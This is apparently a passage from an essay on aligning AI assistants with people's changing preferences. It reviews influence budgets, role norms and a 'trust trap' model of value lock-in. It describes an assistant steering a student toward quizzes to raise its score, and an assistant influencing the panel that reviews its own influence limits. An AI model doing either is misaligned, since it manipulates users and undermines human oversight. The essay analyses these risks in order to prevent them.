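$$B \succ A^+ \succ A, \qquad A \succ B \succ A^+, \qquad A^+ \succ A \succ B.$$

Each of the three judgements is then true with probability 2/3. No other way of dividing confidence among the rankings can make all three more probable, because every ranking violates at least one. Eckersley proved lower bounds of this kind on how uncertain a system must be if it takes a conflicting set of principles seriously.

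His argument is about conflicts between values, but it is also relevant to changing preferences because an AI with a complete ranking may act before people have made up their minds. Tan and colleagues give the example of an AI that steers people into particular careers because its programmers made it treat those careers as best. An AI that leaves two careers unranked when the person does has no reason to steer the person toward either.

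An AI that can't rank A against B still has to act, and any policy that affects which of them comes about will favour one in practice. Eckersley's defenders can reply that the AI should leave such decisions to people, which is sensible when there is time and the people aren't already under its influence. A probability distribution over rankings helps only if the AI doesn't average the rankings into a single utility function, which it could do if each ranking came with utilities on a common scale.

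### The norms of a good assistant

Tan and colleagues agree that values can be incommensurable. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. A person might reasonably have no view about which is better. Tan and colleagues suggest modelling such decisions in three steps. The person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then tries to weigh the values against each other in that context, and finally acts on the resulting ranking, which may be incomplete.

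Tan and colleagues accept reward functions for limited jobs. People buying groceries are usually willing to trade quality against cost, so a shopping tool can maximise a score. But an assistant that moves between jobs and adds up its scores may have a reason to influence which job it is given. Suppose it earns 5 points an hour for helping a student write an essay and 9 for playing quiz games with him. It can then score more by getting him to ask for quizzes. Tan and colleagues would prevent this by giving the assistant preferences only between courses of events with the same schedule of tasks. It would try to help him write a good essay, but would have no preference between an hour of essays and an hour of quizzes. This adapts Thornley's proposal for agents that don't resist being switched off, and Tan and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to build it at scale.

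One proposal is to align a general assistant with the norms of its social role rather than with a person's preferences. Under these norms, a good assistant admits that it may not know what someone wants, and helps with hard choices without pretending that one option is best. It lets the person's values develop in acceptable ways, avoids manipulating her, and refuses to help her harm others. The assistant still has to learn her preferences to be useful, but they don't determine how it should treat her.

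Developers already do something like this when they ask people which of two answers is more helpful or less harmful. The raters judge how well each answer meets a standard, and their judgements may differ from what they would enjoy reading. The proposal is therefore partly a better description of existing practice, which makes it easier to apply than Armstrong's.

It also gives Alice's assistant better guidance than a rule that counts only her preferences. A decent human assistant who had promised to help her eat well might remind her of that, ask whether she had really changed her mind, and then order the burger. We can recognise that as good behaviour, and see that soothing her worries in order to please her later would be bad, without knowing which Alice is the real one.

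Still, the role requires an assistant to permit only "normatively acceptable" kinds of change, and people disagree about which kinds are acceptable. Tan and colleagues propose that the people affected negotiate the norms, with different norms for different AI systems. People with very different values may find it easier to agree on how an assistant should behave than on what makes a good life. This seems true in ordinary cases, but less so for an assistant that talks to teenagers about religion.

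Norms for a role also change. When the psychiatrist Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about 90% preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. By the late 1970s, when Dennis Novack and colleagues asked similar questions, 97% preferred to tell them. A medical AI trained on the norms of 1961 and never updated would have kept hiding cancer diagnoses from patients long after most doctors had stopped.

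### A budget for influence

If AI systems inevitably influence what people want, designers could try to limit that influence directly, as Kanwal and Tran propose in their 2026 paper. In their proposal, the AI tries to improve a person's wellbeing subject to five constraints on how it may change her. Kanwal and Tran consider changes in preferences natural and expected, so they don't try to prevent them.

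Their limit on influence compares two predictions of her preferences $\theta_t$ at each time $t$, one under the AI's policy $\pi$ and the other under a baseline policy $\pi_0$. If $d$ measures the distance between them, then

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max}.$$

Suppose a woman's taste for long articles would stay at 6 out of 10 without a recommender system. With one that favours short videos, it falls to 5.5, 5, 4.5 and 4 over four weeks. The differences add up to 5, so a budget $B$ of 4 would forbid this policy. The other limit, $\delta_{\max}$, is meant to prevent rapid shifts, but as written it caps how far her taste can be from the baseline at any moment, not how quickly it changes.

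The formula compares average predictions, so it can miss some kinds of influence. If a recommender is equally likely to turn a political moderate into a hardliner on either side, her average predicted position stays in the middle, and the formula shows no influence. Comparing the full distribution of predictions instead would fix this.

Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran say it might be minimal intervention in some settings and, in education, what a human tutor would do. If a good tutor would have raised the woman's interest in long articles to 8, an AI that left her at 6 would be 2 points away from the baseline and would use up its budget by doing nothing. They acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline works badly for someone whose current path includes addiction or violence, because helping her may require a large change.

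The remaining constraints concern the kind of change. The AI must not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants and her deeper commitments, and it must not make her factual beliefs less accurate. Looking back at the end of the period, she should endorse what happened. When the AI is unsure what she wants, it should favour keeping her options open.

Suppose Alice's assistant soothes her using only true statements. Relaxed Alice approves when she looks back, just as she did under Carroll and colleagues' final reward. Her beliefs are no less accurate than before, and she may have less inner conflict now that she no longer worries about her health. The influence budget, $B$, is the constraint most likely to stop the assistant, but whether it does depends on numbers that Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave open. They say that their constraints reflect normative choices and aren't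 uniquely correct. Making those choices explicit is useful because a regulator or a user could then argue about the size of $B$.

### When an assistant holds people back

An AI that learns from a person's past may slow her down even if it never tries to persuade her of anything new. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this with a mathematical model of a society in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each user has values $V$, her assistant has a model $M$ of those values, and her social environment favours some values $E$, which shift over time. Leaving out random changes and the influence of friends, the equations are

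$$\dot V = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda(V - M).$$

The user moves towards what her environment favours at a rate $w$, and her assistant pulls her back towards its picture of her at a rate $\alpha$. The assistant updates that picture at a rate $\lambda$. If the environment moves at a steady speed $v$, she ends up trailing behind it by

$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

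With Tomašev and colleagues' default values ($\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$, $w = 0.05$ and $v = 0.002$), she trails by 0.08. The assistant's pull doubles the lag, which would otherwise be 0.04. If the assistant learned five times faster, the lag would be 0.048.

She may not notice, because the distance between her values and the assistant's model of them is $v/\lambda$, or 0.02 here, however strongly the assistant pulls. The assistant therefore still seems like a good match, and she keeps using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In simulations with 1,000 users, stronger pulls also slowed recovery from a sudden change in social conditions.

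They extend the model to an environment that itself responds to what people value. If the environment adjusts to the average user at a rate of 0.05, outside pressures move society at half their original speed when the assistants exert no pull, and at a third of that original speed when they do. A whole society can then fall behind, and nobody would detect this by comparing users.

As a remedy, they suggest that the assistant influence a user less when her preferences are far from those her environment favours, and that it learn about her faster. In their simulation, reducing the influence alone worked less well because the assistant, relying on an outdated model of her, later drew her back.

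The results depend heavily on the assumptions. The assistant in this model pulls people only towards their past, so we should expect a stronger pull to leave them further behind. Tomašev and colleagues present the model as a way to explore ideas with few resources before running richer simulations, and it is useful for that. It also shows that an assistant can cause lock-in just by being familiar and slow to learn, which is easy to miss if we look only for manipulation.

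The proposed remedy needs an independent measure of $E$, the values that suit a person's environment. If a society becomes less tolerant, a dissident's values move further from $E$ while everyone else's move closer. She then counts as maladapted under the model, and an adaptive assistant would give less weight to the tolerant views she used to share with her neighbours. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no prescriptive ethical claims, and that resisting social change may sometimes be a moral necessity. But a real assistant that used their rule would have to treat some changes as ones to keep up with.

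### Standards for acceptable influence

Each of these proposals needs a standard of acceptable influence, though the standard takes a different form in each. Armstrong has to say which situations are reasonable enough for a preference to count, and Yudkowsky which courses of reflection count as growth. An assistance game in which the robot serves current preferences needs a rule about persuasion. Eckersley's partial orderings give an AI fewer reasons to influence people, but they don't limit what it may do to people to bring about the outcomes it does rank as better. Tan and colleagues rely on the norms of a role, Kanwal and Tran on a baseline and a budget, and Tomašev and colleagues on a measure of which social changes people should adapt to.

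Norms about telling patients they have cancer have changed over time, which is a good reason to let people revise the standard. But if the AI scores better under a looser standard, letting a committee revise it makes the process riggable, because the committee has the same role as the parents in the example of the child.

Suppose a panel reviews an assistant's influence budget every year, and all its members use the assistant. They may vote to raise the budget because the assistant has made them comfortable with it. The developers could recruit some members who have never used the assistant and compare how the two groups vote. They could also forbid the assistant from discussing its own rules with the panel. These precautions would have to stay in place as the budget changed, and the assistant must not be able to alter them.

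A fixed rule of this sort requires much less than a stable utility function for a person, because it only has to protect the process by which people decide how much influence to allow. It doesn't have to rank a person's options or predict what they will want in thirty years. Protecting that process is still difficult when most of the information people use comes through AI systems.
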